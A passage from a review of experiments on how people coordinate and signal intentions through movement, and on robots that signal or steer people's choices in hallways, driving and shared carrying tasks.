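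A second game, with four pairs and four people playing alone, had a similar result. Two players pull a virtual mass towards a target, and each needs to move it a certain distance along their own axis. If that distance is 10 centimetres for both and the axes are at right angles, players who pull along their own axes must each move their handle 10 centimetres against a spring. If both pull diagonally, each moves only 7.1 centimetres. But if one player pulls diagonally, the other can finish by pulling 5 centimetres along their own axis, which leaves the first player 5 centimetres short. On average, pairs ended up pulling along their own axes and people playing alone pulled diagonally, though individual games differed a lot from both patterns.

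In ordinary versions of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate almost half the time. Braun and colleagues suggest that their pairs cooperated less partly because they knew when the experiment would end, and partly because a player could cooperate just slightly, which gives the other little reason to reciprocate. A simpler possibility is that the players couldn't tell there was anything to cooperate about, because someone who feels a stiff spring doesn't know that a partner's choice made it stiff. A robot that relies on a person's goodwill would have the same problem if the person couldn't perceive how their movements affected it.

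Pairs don't settle exactly on the equilibrium either. Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions*, had physically linked pairs play three prisoner's dilemmas that shared a Nash equilibrium but differed in their payoffs. Behaviour shifted between the games as a quantal response equilibrium predicts. In this equilibrium, people choose better actions more often but not always, and they make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff. A partner model therefore needs to include how much people stand to lose, not just which outcome they prefer.

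The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, but the cyclist and the pedestrian have to settle on one of several. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2011), in *Motor coordination*, studied games with several equilibria. Two of them were "choosing sides", which resembles the head-on meeting on a wide path, and Chicken, which resembles the bollards. The others were the stag hunt, where each player chooses between a safe option and a better one that needs both players, and the battle of the sexes, where both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. Again the players felt their payoffs as resistance, and they had to reach the same equilibrium within a single arm movement.

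The pairs managed this on most trials. They were more likely to succeed when they started close to an equilibrium, and the timing of the two players' responses differed between successful and failed trials, which fits a leader-follower game. But *Motor coordination* compares successful trials with failed ones, so it can't establish that a player who deliberately moves early will get their way. Pairs did resolve the real goal conflicts in Chicken and the battle of the sexes through movement alone, though giving way took only a little extra effort.

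### Signals between partners with different aims

Unlike the players in these games, one player in *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions* (Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Braun, 2015) had private information that the other wanted. Each player controlled one dimension of a shared cursor. The sender knew how far away a hidden target was, and the receiver had to reach that far. The sender scored more points the further the receiver reached, and so had a reason to make the target seem distant. But the sender could signal only by moving, and lost more points for larger movements. After each trial, the receiver found out where the target had been.

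*Sensorimotor interactions as signaling games* (Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Braun, 2014) adapts its task from the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which education is a costly signal of ability. Such games can end in pooling, as with the cyclists who all shout, or in a separating equilibrium, where the signal varies with the truth and the receiver can rely on it. Leibfried and colleagues observed both. Because the theory permits both outcomes, a stronger test was whether signalling changed with the conditions. In most pairs, senders signalled less when signalling cost more, and also when the target's position varied less, so that the receiver had less to learn. The researchers could also predict the size of these changes after fitting the model to how variable each participant's signals were.

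So people do signal to a partner whose aims differ from their own, and roughly when theory predicts they will. Conditions were unusually favourable, because the researchers told both players about the aims and the possibility of signalling, and the receiver could check each signal against the truth moments later. The players also had nothing to divide between them. A receiver who learns the target's distance can just reach that far, but a pedestrian who learns that a cyclist wants to go first still has to decide whether to let them.

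### When only one partner knows the target

Most experiments on exaggerated movement involve partners who want the same thing. In *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action* (Vesper and Richardson, 2014), pairs tapped targets in time with each other, but only one partner, the leader, knew where the targets were. When the follower could see the whole movement, leaders raised their hands higher than usual between taps, and higher still for more distant targets, which made the correct target easier to tell from the others. They didn't do this when the follower could see only part of the movement, so the exaggeration can't have been just a side effect of knowing the target.

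In a second experiment, independent observers predicted the target more easily when leaders adapted their movements in this way, so the exaggeration carried usable information. It is less clear whether the exaggeration improved the pairs' own performance. Vesper and Richardson found that pairs coordinated more closely and steadily when followers had a full view rather than a partial one. But a full view also showed followers more of every ordinary movement, which could explain the improvement.

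In *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013) recorded the movements in more detail. Seven pairs of people sat face to face, each person with a bottle-shaped object to grasp. Its thin upper part required a fingertip grip and its thick lower part a whole-hand grip. One person in each pair heard a high or low tone indicating which part to grasp. The other heard only "same" or "opposite", so had to work out from their partner's movement which part the partner was going to grasp. Each pair earned money for grasping their objects at nearly the same moment.

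Nobody called either person a leader, but people moved differently when they had the tone. They lifted the wrist higher when reaching for the upper part and kept it lower when reaching for the lower part. Their fingertip grips were smaller and less variable, and they reached top speed earlier, which left the partner more time to react. However, Sacheli and colleagues compared leaders with followers, not with people grasping a bottle alone, so some of the difference could come from followers moving less distinctly while they waited to see what the leader would do.

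When followers had to grasp the lower part while the leader reached for the upper one, their wrists rose higher than necessary, as if they were copying the leader. The more they did this, the less synchronised the pair was. The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.29, so copying accounted for about 8% of the variation in synchrony. Still, it suggests a possible problem for legible motion, since a bigger signal might make the goal clearer but also pull the partner's hand in the wrong direction.

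In *Interactional leader–follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions*, Candidi, Curioni and colleagues (2015) examined whether leaders stop exaggerating their movements once their partner knows what to expect. Pairs performed grasps in sets of three, and a follower who had learned the pattern could predict the third grasp from the first two. Leaders adjusted how much they signalled based on the history of the interaction, while followers' copying depended more on what the leader was doing at that moment. The leaders' signalling improved the pair's later performance, which is the most direct evidence here that signalling improves results, at least for partners with a shared aim.

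This supports the idea that people signal when they need to, as does Leibfried and colleagues' finding that senders signalled less to better-informed receivers. The review *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* describes the opposite case, in which expert pianists playing duets raised their fingers higher when they could hear less of each other. This helped them stay in time. None of these results shows people dropping the signal completely as soon as their partner understands, which the theory described earlier would recommend. A leader can't see exactly when a follower becomes certain, and a little extra movement is an easy precaution.

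### Partners joined by a physical link

Two people carrying a table can sense each other's intentions by touch as well as by sight. Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2019), in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, studied how partners connected by touch resolve a disagreement. Seventeen pairs watched two brief displays, and each person separately judged which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they chose together by moving a shared cursor left or right with linked handles that let each feel the other's force. A curtain and headphones kept them from seeing or hearing each other.

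The results fit a model in which partners weight their opinions by confidence. If sensitivity means how well someone detects small differences in contrast, the model predicts that

pair's sensitivity ÷ better partner's sensitivity = 0.71 + 0.71 × (weaker partner's sensitivity ÷ better partner's sensitivity).

Two equally good partners should therefore do 42% better together than either would alone. If one is only a fifth as sensitive as the other, the pair should do 15% worse than its better member, because the weaker partner's confident mistakes count too. The pair should break even with its better member when the weaker partner is about 0.41 times as sensitive as the stronger. In the experiment, pairs of similar ability did beat their better members, while the few very unequal pairs did worse than their better members. The line that best fit the data had an intercept of 0.66 and a slope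 of 0.64, which would put the break-even ratio at 0.53.

Pairs took 2.9 seconds on average to agree, compared with about 14 seconds for pairs who talked in an earlier study. The best predictor of the outcome was the direction of the first small handle movement by either partner, less than a tenth of the way to the target. It matched the final choice 88.5% of the time. The partner whose choice prevailed also pushed harder, with a peak force of 0.75 newtons compared with the other partner's 0.43.

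Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that people convey confidence by moving early and pushing firmly. This is plausible, because people tend to decide faster when they are surer. But the cursor followed the average of the two handles, so a harder push also moved it directly, however the partner interpreted it. The link therefore allows signalling and steering at once, and this experiment can't fully separate them. Joint decisions did take much longer than individual ones, which suggests that partners weren't simply giving in to whoever moved first. The partners disagreed about what they had seen, but they had no goal conflict, because both wanted the right answer.

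Pace is closer to a matter of preference. Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026), in *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, measured how fast 20 people turned their wrists to reach targets when they could choose their own speed. They then connected the same people in pairs through motorised wrist supports that simulated an elastic band. With the stiffer band and the furthest target, the force between partners was only about a tenth of what it would have been if each had kept to their own speed.

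Differences in pace between pairs depended more on the slower partner than on the faster one. But on average, both slow and fast partners moved faster together than they had alone, even though nobody rewarded them for speed. Verdel and colleagues' computer model explains the pace partly by each person's uncertainty about when the other will move. So a robot that helps someone carry a table shouldn't assume that the person will want to move at the same speed as they would alone.

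Better coordination doesn't always produce a better result. In *Partner-sourced haptic feedback rather than environmental inputs drives coordination improvement* (Liu, Leib and colleagues, 2025), 15 pairs balanced a virtual board, with one person at each end, and rolled a ball to a target as quickly as possible. For the first five pairs, the researchers switched the force feedback on and off. When it was on, partners spent about 5 percentage points more of their time tilting the board in the same direction, and one followed the other's movements with less delay, but they were no faster at moving the ball to the target.

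With the other ten pairs, the researchers separated the forces caused by the partner's movement from those caused by the ball and board. The better coordination came mainly from the partner's forces. Completion times again stayed about the same, except that participants were slower when they felt recorded forces unrelated to the task. Participants could watch the ball on a screen, so touch may have added little information that they needed to finish quickly.

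Physical links also help pairs divide up roles. In *Learning acquisition of consistent leader–follower relationships depends on implicit haptic interactions* (2023), pairs carried a simulated beam while keeping it level. They developed consistent leader and follower roles even though nobody had told them that they were working with another person, but only when the force feedback was strong.

### When partners want different things

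*Computational joint action* (2024) studies a situation closer to a conflict. Two linked players moved from a start to a target, and each had their own point to pass through on the way. They could visit the two points in either order, and both orders were equally good as long as the players chose the same one. Some players could only feel their partner, while others also had visual information. Pairs behaved in various ways, and the researchers' classification included players who attended only to their own point. Two equally good options didn't guarantee that a pair would agree on one.

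*How coordination emerges during real-time social interaction* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization, describes a larger experiment in which 58 pairs sat face to face and moved around a shared virtual space to collect rewards. Players could take some rewards alone but had to cooperate to get others. Without being told to cooperate or compete, each pair settled into one or a mixture of the two. In many pairs, one player was more skilled and could have earned more by competing, yet many of these players cooperated.

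This result differs greatly from the drift towards defection in Braun and colleagues' games. The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute this to one cause, but being able to see the other person is an obvious candidate. A model that predicted the players' choices accurately used the layout of their paths, small cues in their movements and their recent choices. Movement cues were therefore only part of how these pairs arrived at an arrangement. A stable arrangement could just as well be competitive.

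People may also feel bound by expectations that payoff tables don't include. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, discuss two colleagues who smoke together every afternoon without ever having agreed to. If one doesn't turn up, the other may feel owed an explanation, more so after years than after weeks. They argue that eye contact or a cooperative way of moving can also create a sense of commitment. A pedestrian who has looked at the cyclist and slowed down might then feel obliged to let the cyclist through. The paper makes a philosophical argument and doesn't test it in an experiment, and a curtain between two participants would hide the eye contact and movement that the argument depends on.

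### Applying the results to robots

The samples in these experiments are small, often between four and seventeen pairs, and the pairs had a great deal of practice together. Braun and colleagues' players made 800 movements with the same partner. A cyclist and a pedestrian meeting at the bollards get one attempt, with a stranger, and either may be looking elsewhere. The experimenters also decide who knows what, whereas the cyclist and pedestrian both have their own intentions and neither has been assigned to follow. The studies are therefore a more reliable guide to the form a robot's signal should take than to the effect it will have. Early, consistent movements that differ clearly from the alternatives are a reasonable starting point for a robot whose partner wants to coordinate.

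A robot may not have to adapt to a person who is adapting to it. In one experiment in *Reciprocal information flow and role distribution support joint action coordination*, followers had to keep in time with leaders who didn't respond to them. The followers sped up at corners, slowed down on straight lines and cut corners to match the leader. Their timing was not detectably worse than in another of the paper's experiments, although a further analysis found no strong evidence that the two were equal. A robot's predictability might make up for some lack of responsiveness, as long as the person is willing to follow.

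Force is harder for a robot to copy. Among people, a firm early push may be a fair sign of confidence, but a motor can push with 0.75 newtons just as easily when the robot is wrong. A designer would have to make the robot push in proportion to how sure it is. Even then, the rule would work poorly when one partner is far better informed, since the very unequal pairs in Pezzulo and colleagues' experiment would have done better to let the better-informed partner decide.

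## Experiments with robots that signal their intention

In the video tests described earlier, Dragan and Srinivasa found that a bent reach made the goal easier to guess than a direct one. But even the direct reach scored more than twice as high as random guessing, and the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. The viewers also only had to guess, and recognising a goal sooner is useful only if a person can then act on it.

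### Watching a robot and working with it

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so participants could start sooner if they recognised early which cup the robot was reaching for. The main test was the third order, where the cups stood close together and far from the robot. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot. One used legible motion, one used predictable motion, and one used "functional" motion from a standard planner that only makes sure the robot reaches the goal and avoids collisions.

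On the third order, participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. On the first order, where the cups were further apart, there was no difference. But even on the third order, total time to finish did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Some participants who had recognised the cup early looked back at the robot to check, which delayed them in gathering the ingredients. Participants were much slower on both measures with functional motion, though the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible from a small set of functional paths.

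Working with the robot also changed which movements seemed natural. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they expected, and some said the direct reach was inefficient or seemed to head for the wrong cup at first. When 16 people watched videos online without coordinating with the robot, they chose the direct reach as the expected one about 70% of the time. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people who depend on a movement come to see the version that is easier to work with as the one they would have expected. An exaggerated movement may therefore seem less odd to a co-worker than tests on viewers suggest.

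The robot never responded to the participant, and the participant had no reason to prefer one cup over another, which made it easier to isolate the effect of the signal. In a hallway, by contrast, the observer is also moving and may already be heading for the side the robot is about to take.

### Signalling a side in a hallway

Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, in which 45 people walked back and forth putting stickers on a pad at each end. A slim wheeled robot travelled the other way each time, so it met them head-on. Each participant met five versions of the robot, for about 80 seconds per version.

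All five used the same planner. Twenty times a second, it compared 250 possible movements over the next three seconds and scored them for progress and safety. It assumed that the person would keep the same speed and direction, so it didn't predict how they would react to the robot. The versions differed in what the planner added to the score:

- **No signal:** nothing was added.
- **Destination:** the robot earned a bonus for making it clear which end of the hallway it was heading for.
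- **Fixed side:** the robot earned a bonus for making its passing side clear. The researchers assigned the side at random, and the robot kept to it throughout the encounter.
- **Adaptive side:** the bonus was the same, but the robot inferred from the person's movement which side they were less likely to take, and chose that one.
- **Social Momentum:** the robot exaggerated whichever passing side was already emerging from both parties' movements.

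Participants rated each robot's competence and the discomfort it caused on nine-point scales. The researchers also calculated how long before the closest approach the two had settled on a safe pass, and how much of the avoidance the robot had done:

| Version | Competence | Discomfort | Settled before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
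| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People rated the two adaptive robots, adaptive side and Social Momentum, significantly more competent than the other three. Discomfort ratings for the adaptive-side robot differed significantly from those for the fixed-side and destination robots, and no other differences in discomfort were significant. People walked more smoothly when the robot signalled a side. Their average acceleration, which rises with abrupt changes of speed, was significantly lower with all three side-signalling robots than with the destination robot or the one that gave no signal.

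Signalling and adapting seem to have had separate benefits. The fixed-side robot settled the pass almost a second earlier than the robot that didn't signal, but participants rated the two equally competent. Making the side adaptive raised the competence rating by 0.6 points but didn't settle the pass any earlier. Every version that took the side the person had left free also exaggerated its movement, so we can't tell whether adapting without the exaggeration would have earned the same ratings.

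The clearest way for the destination robot to signal that it was heading to the far end of the hallway was to drive straight there, so the bonus rewarded it for staying in people's way. Participants complained that it ignored their location and took the path they were already on. Its poor results therefore don't show that people dislike knowing where a robot is going.

Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell "where the robot wants to go" did not differ significantly between the versions. This is the most awkward of several null results, because the rating is close to the definition of legibility. The wording may partly explain it, since everyone knew that the robot was going to the other end of the hallway and the question didn't mention sides. There were also no significant differences in how much unnecessary turning people did, or in how much effort or time pressure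 they reported.

The main evidence that people understood the robot's signal is therefore the settling time, which Goyal and colleagues analysed only after finding no difference in those ratings. They counted a pass as settled once the person and the robot would come no closer than 0.8 metres, centre to centre, if both kept their current speed and direction. They interpret an earlier settling time as a sign that the person recognised sooner which side the robot was taking. But the robot can increase this predicted clearance by itself. Suppose it is 4 metres from a person walking straight at it at 1.1 metres per second. If the robot, moving at its top speed of 0.33 metres per second, turns 30 degrees to one side, the predicted clearance rises from zero to 0.47 metres before the person has done anything. An earlier settling time therefore shows better coordination, but it does not necessarily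 mean that the person understood the robot better.

### Distracted pedestrians

For their second study, Goyal and colleagues recruited another 45 people, who walked the same hallway while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They met the adaptive-side robot, the Social Momentum robot and the robot without a signal. The task did distract people, who reported about twice the mental demand of the first group and slowed from 1.11 to 0.96 metres per second.

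The ratings no longer showed a difference between the robots, but coordination still differed. Pairs settled how they would pass each other 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds before it with the adaptive-side robot and 0.81 seconds before it with no signal. People also accelerated significantly less with Social Momentum than with no signal, while the adaptive-side robot's advantage was not statistically significant.

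The observer formula described earlier predicts that a given movement will convince a distracted person less, whereas Goyal and colleagues had expected signals to help distracted people more. They found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any version. In an exploratory analysis, the reduction in acceleration with Social Momentum was 0.12 metres per second squared among slower distracted walkers and 0.25 among faster ones, but the overall test for an effect of walking speed was not significant.

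One possible explanation is that people respond to a robot's movement without consciously interpreting it, as Goyal and colleagues suggest. Another is that people could look around for much of the task, since they had to look at the phone only to answer. The robot also moved at a fifteenth of the speed of a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second, so a person who glanced up late still had time to react.

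### Two ways of committing to a side

Social Momentum, which Mavrogiannis and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a quantity from physics. For two people or robots in motion, the angular momentum of the pair is proportional to

(distance by which they will miss each other) × (speed at which they are moving relative to each other),

with a plus sign if they will pass on one side and a minus sign if they will pass on the other. If they are heading straight for each other, it is zero. If they will miss each other by 30 centimetres at a relative speed of 1.4 metres per second, it is 0.42, and doubling the gap doubles it. The robot earns a bonus for making the number larger without changing its sign. If a pedestrian drifts slightly to one side, this makes the robot move the other way, and the small offset becomes an obvious one.

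This calculation is also a reason for caution about the hallway results. Predicted clearance determines the settling time and is also the first factor in the formula, so Social Momentum was maximising something very close to the measure on which it came first. Its lower acceleration figures and higher competence ratings are better evidence in its favour, because they don't follow from the formula.

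But what if neither party has drifted? A robot and a pedestrian who are perfectly aligned could each wait for the other to choose. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, deal with this by giving the robot an "opinion" z, which is positive for left, negative for right and zero for undecided. It changes according to

rate of change of z = −d·z + u·tanh(α·z + γ·h + b).

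The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero. In the second term, h is a hint from the direction the person is walking, b is any bias the robot has towards one side, and γ and α are weights. The tanh function keeps its result between −1 and 1. The robot's attention, u, rises as a person approaches.

Suppose d and α are both 1, the robot has no bias, and the person is walking straight at it. A tiny wobble gives the robot an opinion of 0.01. If attention, u, is 0.5, the opinion shrinks at about 0.005 per second and the robot carries straight on. If attention is 2, the opinion starts growing at about 0.01 per second and levels off at about 1.9. The switch happens at u = d/α, which is 1 here. Above that value, being undecided is unstable, so any tiny wobble will make the robot choose a side, even if nothing favours one over the other.

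Once it has a firm opinion, the robot turns away from its direct route by a set angle. Cathcart and colleagues tested angles of 45 and 30 degrees. The robot was biased to the left, to the right or not at all, and the walker went left, went right or acted as if unaware of the robot. They ran each of the nine combinations five times at each angle, for a total of 90 runs. The results supported the prediction that the robot would break out of indecision. The choice of angle involved a trade-off between passing reliably with plenty of room and passing efficiently. In other trials, the robot got past two people who walked and paused in various ways.

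The robot needs only people's positions and directions, and no model of how they respond. The method guarantees that the robot won't stay undecided, but it doesn't guarantee everyone's safety. *Socially-Aware Opinion-Based Navigation with Oval Limit Cycles* (2024) adds a repelling field around each person to prevent collisions. The tests also examine only whether the robot gets past people, and don't establish that people learn anything from its early turn.

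### Movement compared with lights, text and speech

A robot could avoid these subtleties by displaying the words "passing on your left". In the video study by Cohen and colleagues, people predicted a four-legged robot's next action far more accurately from text or speech than from its body movements. Their predictions were three times as accurate with body movement as with no signal, but they felt less sure of them, rating their confidence at an average of about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.7 with no signal.

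Text and speech each raised people's confidence in their predictions above 5.5. On a path, this confidence could matter more than accuracy, because a pedestrian who guesses correctly but doesn't trust the guess may still stop. Adding a second signal that agreed with the first did not make predictions more accurate than text or speech alone.

Confidence fell when signals contradicted each other, for example when the robot leaned left under a sign indicating a right turn, but not below its level with no signal. It fell more when body movement contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals conflicted. The movements of a robot with a screen therefore still have to match its message. Trust in the robot to move safely did not differ significantly between conditions.

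The people in this study only watched the robot, like those in the first experiments on legible arms. None of them had to get past it, so we can't tell from this study whether a sign changes what a pedestrian does.

### Who adapts to whom

A robot that adapts its signal to the person is partly conceding to them. The adaptive-side robot observes which side the pedestrian seems to be choosing, then conspicuously takes the other, so the pedestrian influences the robot at least as much as the reverse. The signal still helps because it confirms early that the pedestrian's choice is safe, but the robot gets only the space the pedestrian was already leaving it.

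The fixed-side robot had more effect on where people went. Pairs passed on the customary side in 76% and 81% of encounters with the two robots that signalled no side, but in about 51% with the fixed-side robot, which signalled the customary side half the time. If people used the customary side at least 76% of the time when the robot signalled it, they used it at most about 26% of the time when the robot signalled the other side. So when the robot chose the unusual side, people went along with it in roughly three quarters of encounters or more. Some of this was probably steering, since a robot that has moved over leaves more room on one side, even for people who haven't read its intention.

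A designer may therefore have to choose between influence and approval. Participants described the fixed-side robot as "aimless" and said it didn't adapt to how they walked. In a hallway the choice matters fairly little, because both sides lead to the same place. At the bollards, a robot that always signals the option the pedestrian leaves free will signal that it is waiting whenever the pedestrian wants to go first. Under the payoffs used earlier, it loses 2 points each time, and people may learn to take advantage of it.

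The opinion model lets designers adjust how readily the robot gives way to a person. Before the robot has begun to turn, it favours left if γ·h + b is positive and right if it is negative, where b is the robot's bias and h is the tangent of the angle between the person's heading and the line to the robot. With γ = 3 and a bias of 0.5 towards the left, a person can override the bias by walking at more than about 9.5 degrees to that line, in the direction that favours the right. Doubling the bias raises this angle to about 18 degrees. The robot gives way more readily when γ is larger or the bias is smaller.

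People may give way to a robot even when it signals nothing. Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, had seven people walk across a gymnasium while a robot crossed their path at 1.4 metres per second without reacting to them. In 174 of the 243 trials, the walker was initially on course to cross first, but in 70 of those (40%) they let the robot go ahead. Walkers who were initially on course to cross second never went first. Those who gave up the lead had to change the predicted clearance about twice as much as those who started behind and stayed there.

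Vassallo and colleagues suggest that people gave way because they were unsure how the robot would behave, had little experience with robots and didn't want to be hit by something that looked heavy. The instructions may have contributed, since they told participants that an "obstacle" might get in their way, and people don't expect an obstacle to stop. Whatever the reason, not every pedestrian who gives way to a signalling robot does so because of the signal. People also did most of the avoiding in the hallway experiment, where the robot did only 23% of it even with Social Momentum.

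Pressing harder can also drive people away. In *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others*, Sakamoto and Takeuchi (2026) describe a virtual robot that offers objects to people. It has a number for how strongly it tries to approach, and adjusts this towards its estimate of how willing the person is:

change at each step = ψ × (person's estimated willingness − robot's current level).

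The constant ψ (psi) stands for consideration. If the estimate stays the same, a robot with ψ = 0.01 closes half the gap in about 69 steps, while one with ψ = 0.001 takes about 693 steps and keeps approaching in the meantime.

Twenty-three people in virtual-reality headsets walked between poles, with the robot in the middle. They veered off course significantly more with the least considerate robot than with the others. Their average deviation with this robot was 0.29, on a scale from 0 (walking straight to the pole) to 1 (walking at right angles to it), compared with 0.20 to 0.22 for two more considerate robots and one that wandered at random. People probably also avoided the least considerate robot more over ten walks. The robot's level of consideration made no significant difference when the target was an object it was holding, because the person and the robot both had the goal of meeting.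 The least considerate robot clearly changed people's behaviour, but the change worked against its goal of meeting them, so it was not influence in the sense used here.

A robot can also try its own preference first and concede if that fails. Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, had 30 people carry an object to one of four places, where a robot would come to receive it. The robot predicted where the person was going and also worked out which place was closest to itself. If the two differed, it headed for a point in between:

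robot's target = γ × (closest place) + (1 − γ) × (person's predicted place),

where γ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the one in the opinion model. The further the robot leaned towards its own preference, the more visibly it was suggesting a change of plan. If the person kept going elsewhere, the robot could slow down and ask them to choose.

Bo and colleagues report that in 54% of the trials that ended at the two places nearer the robot, people had set out for a different place and switched without the robot speaking. In another 30%, the robot changed course to meet the person at the place they had chosen, and in the remaining 16% it asked. One participant thought at first that the robot was going to the wrong place, then realised that it was guiding them.

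These people had little reason to resist, because no place in the task was better for them than another. It is also unclear whether the robot gained much. Trials with this behaviour took 8.3 seconds longer on average, although participants rated the robot's speed as no less appropriate. The suggestion saved the robot some distance, but if its aim was to finish the handover quickly, it should have gone where the person was already heading.

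## Experiments with robots that steer a person's choice

Signalling works only if people notice the robot's movement and interpret it correctly. Steering depends less on this because it changes which action is best for them. Researchers have tried steering in driving, shared tasks and direct physical contact. In each case, it matters whether the person also benefited, whether they knew what the robot was doing, and whether a robot that didn't steer would have done as well.

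### A car that plans around the driver's reply

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) shaped much of this work. The car in the study had to predict how a driver would respond to each action it might take, which required an estimate of what drivers want. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain people's actions.

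Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, later described the procedure. People drive in a simulator, and the researchers describe each moment by a list of features, such as the distance to the lane edges and to other cars. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features. The model assumes that drivers usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

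P(action) ∝ exp(w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …).

A computer then searches for the weights w that make the recorded driving most probable. Suppose braking always slows a car by 5 metres per second but leaves more room behind the car ahead. If drivers brake 90% of the time when this gains them 10 metres, and 50% of the time when it gains them 4 metres, the weights must be about 0.37 per metre of room and 0.29 per metre per second of speed. The model can then predict cases that are not in the recordings, such as that 75% of drivers would brake to gain 7 metres.

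Using this model of drivers, the car solved the nested problem described earlier and produced the merging and backing-up manoeuvres mentioned at the start. It also blocked two lanes to get a driver into a third. The researchers programmed none of these manoeuvres, but in some cases they chose the effect, such as getting the driver to change lanes, and the car worked out how to achieve it.

The user study tested whether real people would respond as planned, by slowing down, changing lanes or going first. Sadigh and colleagues concluded that the car could produce the intended responses. By this measure, steering succeeds if the driver responds as intended, whether or not the driver benefits. The driver at the intersection gained by going first, while the driver who braked for the merging car lost a little time. The planner could signal the intended response only through the manoeuvre itself.

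In an extended version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) reported that the car was more efficient when it planned for the other driver's reaction than when it treated that driver as a moving obstacle. This is the right comparison for showing that influence helps the car, but it doesn't measure how much that influence disadvantages the other driver.

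The car also depends heavily on its model of drivers, and the model's weights come from people in a simulator. If the model overstates how much people will give up for extra room, the car will pull in front of someone who isn't going to brake. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) describes a planner that considers several possible reactions and keeps revising its choice. A person and a simulated robot car each had to move into the other's lane. The robot nudged towards the line between the lanes, predicting that the person would yield. In one trial the person kept accelerating, so the robot braked and let them through.

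That robot's objective included only its own losses. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a penalty for the inconvenience a car causes others, and reports that courtesy also helps explain recorded human driving. Suppose the cyclist at the bollards counts each point the pedestrian loses as c points of the cyclist's own. Going first then counts as a loss of 2c points and waiting as a loss of 2, so the cyclist should give way only if c is above 1. If the pedestrian is late for a train and would lose 5 points by waiting, the cyclist should give way whenever c is above 0.4. A courteous car therefore still steers people, but less often when they would lose a lot by it.

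A more recent paper, *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), studied how drivers feel about such encounters. It used recordings of people at intersections where it was unclear who should yield, and built a car that responded to other drivers in similar ways. In a virtual-reality driving simulator, people had more positive experiences with this car than with one that always yielded or one that never did. The finding supports making cars responsive, but responsiveness is only part of influence, since a car can respond to people without getting them to do things that serve the car's goals.

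### Pushing the adaptable and yielding to the stubborn

Merging takes seconds, but a person and a robot carrying a table through a doorway may disagree for some time about which way to turn it. Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the robot try its own plan first and use the person's reaction to decide whether to persist.

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes the model, in which turning the table clockwise is one "mode" and turning it anticlockwise is another. If the person sees that the robot is following a different mode, they switch to it at the next step with probability α, called their adaptability. Someone with α = 1 switches almost surely, while someone with α = 0 never does. As *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) explains, the model also assumes that people respond only to the last few steps, because they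 have limited time and memory.

Suppose turning the table clockwise is worth 20 points to the pair and turning it anticlockwise is worth 15. The person starts turning it anticlockwise, and the pair loses 1 point for each step they spend pulling against each other. If the person's α is 0.8, the disagreement lasts 1.25 steps on average, so a robot that insists on clockwise can expect 18.75 points. If α is zero, the person never switches, and a robot that keeps insisting will never get the table out of the room.

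Suppose the robot thinks that both kinds of person are equally likely. If it gives way at once, the pair gets 15 points. If it insists for one step, the person switches with probability 0.4 and the pair gets 19. If the person doesn't switch, the robot's belief that they are adaptable drops from 50% to 17%. Insisting again would certainly lose 1 point, with only a 13% chance of gaining 5, so the robot should give way, and the pair gets 14. Insisting once and then giving way if the person doesn't switch therefore averages 16 points, which is better than giving way at once.

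*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarises the experiments, with results from carrying and moving objects together, social navigation and shared control of a robot arm. Teams performed significantly better with a robot that tried to change the person's preference than with one that only adapted to it, because many people went along with the first robot's plan. Participants gave the two robots similar trust ratings. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of this field, lists a sample of 69 for the original table-carrying study.

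These results are encouraging for steering in a shared task. People benefited from the better team performance and could see the disagreement as it happened, although seeing a robot pull the other way wouldn't tell them that it was estimating how stubborn they were. The similar trust ratings are evidence against the worry that people will resent any robot that pushes back, though they don't prove that trust was equal.

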